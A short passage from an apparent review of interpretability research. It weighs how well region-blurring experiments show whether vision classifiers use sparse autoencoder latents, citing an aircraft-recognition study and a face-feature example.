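These pictures help show what a latent means, but not whether a classifier would use it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to testing this, using a network trained to identify aircraft. Blurring the regions where selected latents were active weakened the network's evidence for its answer more than blurring random regions did. But blurring a region removes everything in it, including whatever activates other latents. It may also miss the cause of the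 latent's activity, which can lie outside the active region. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* describes a latent that seemed to respond to open mouths but also needed eyes and a nose to activate. To test whether the classifier uses a latent, a researcher would have to change that latent alone and record which answers change.
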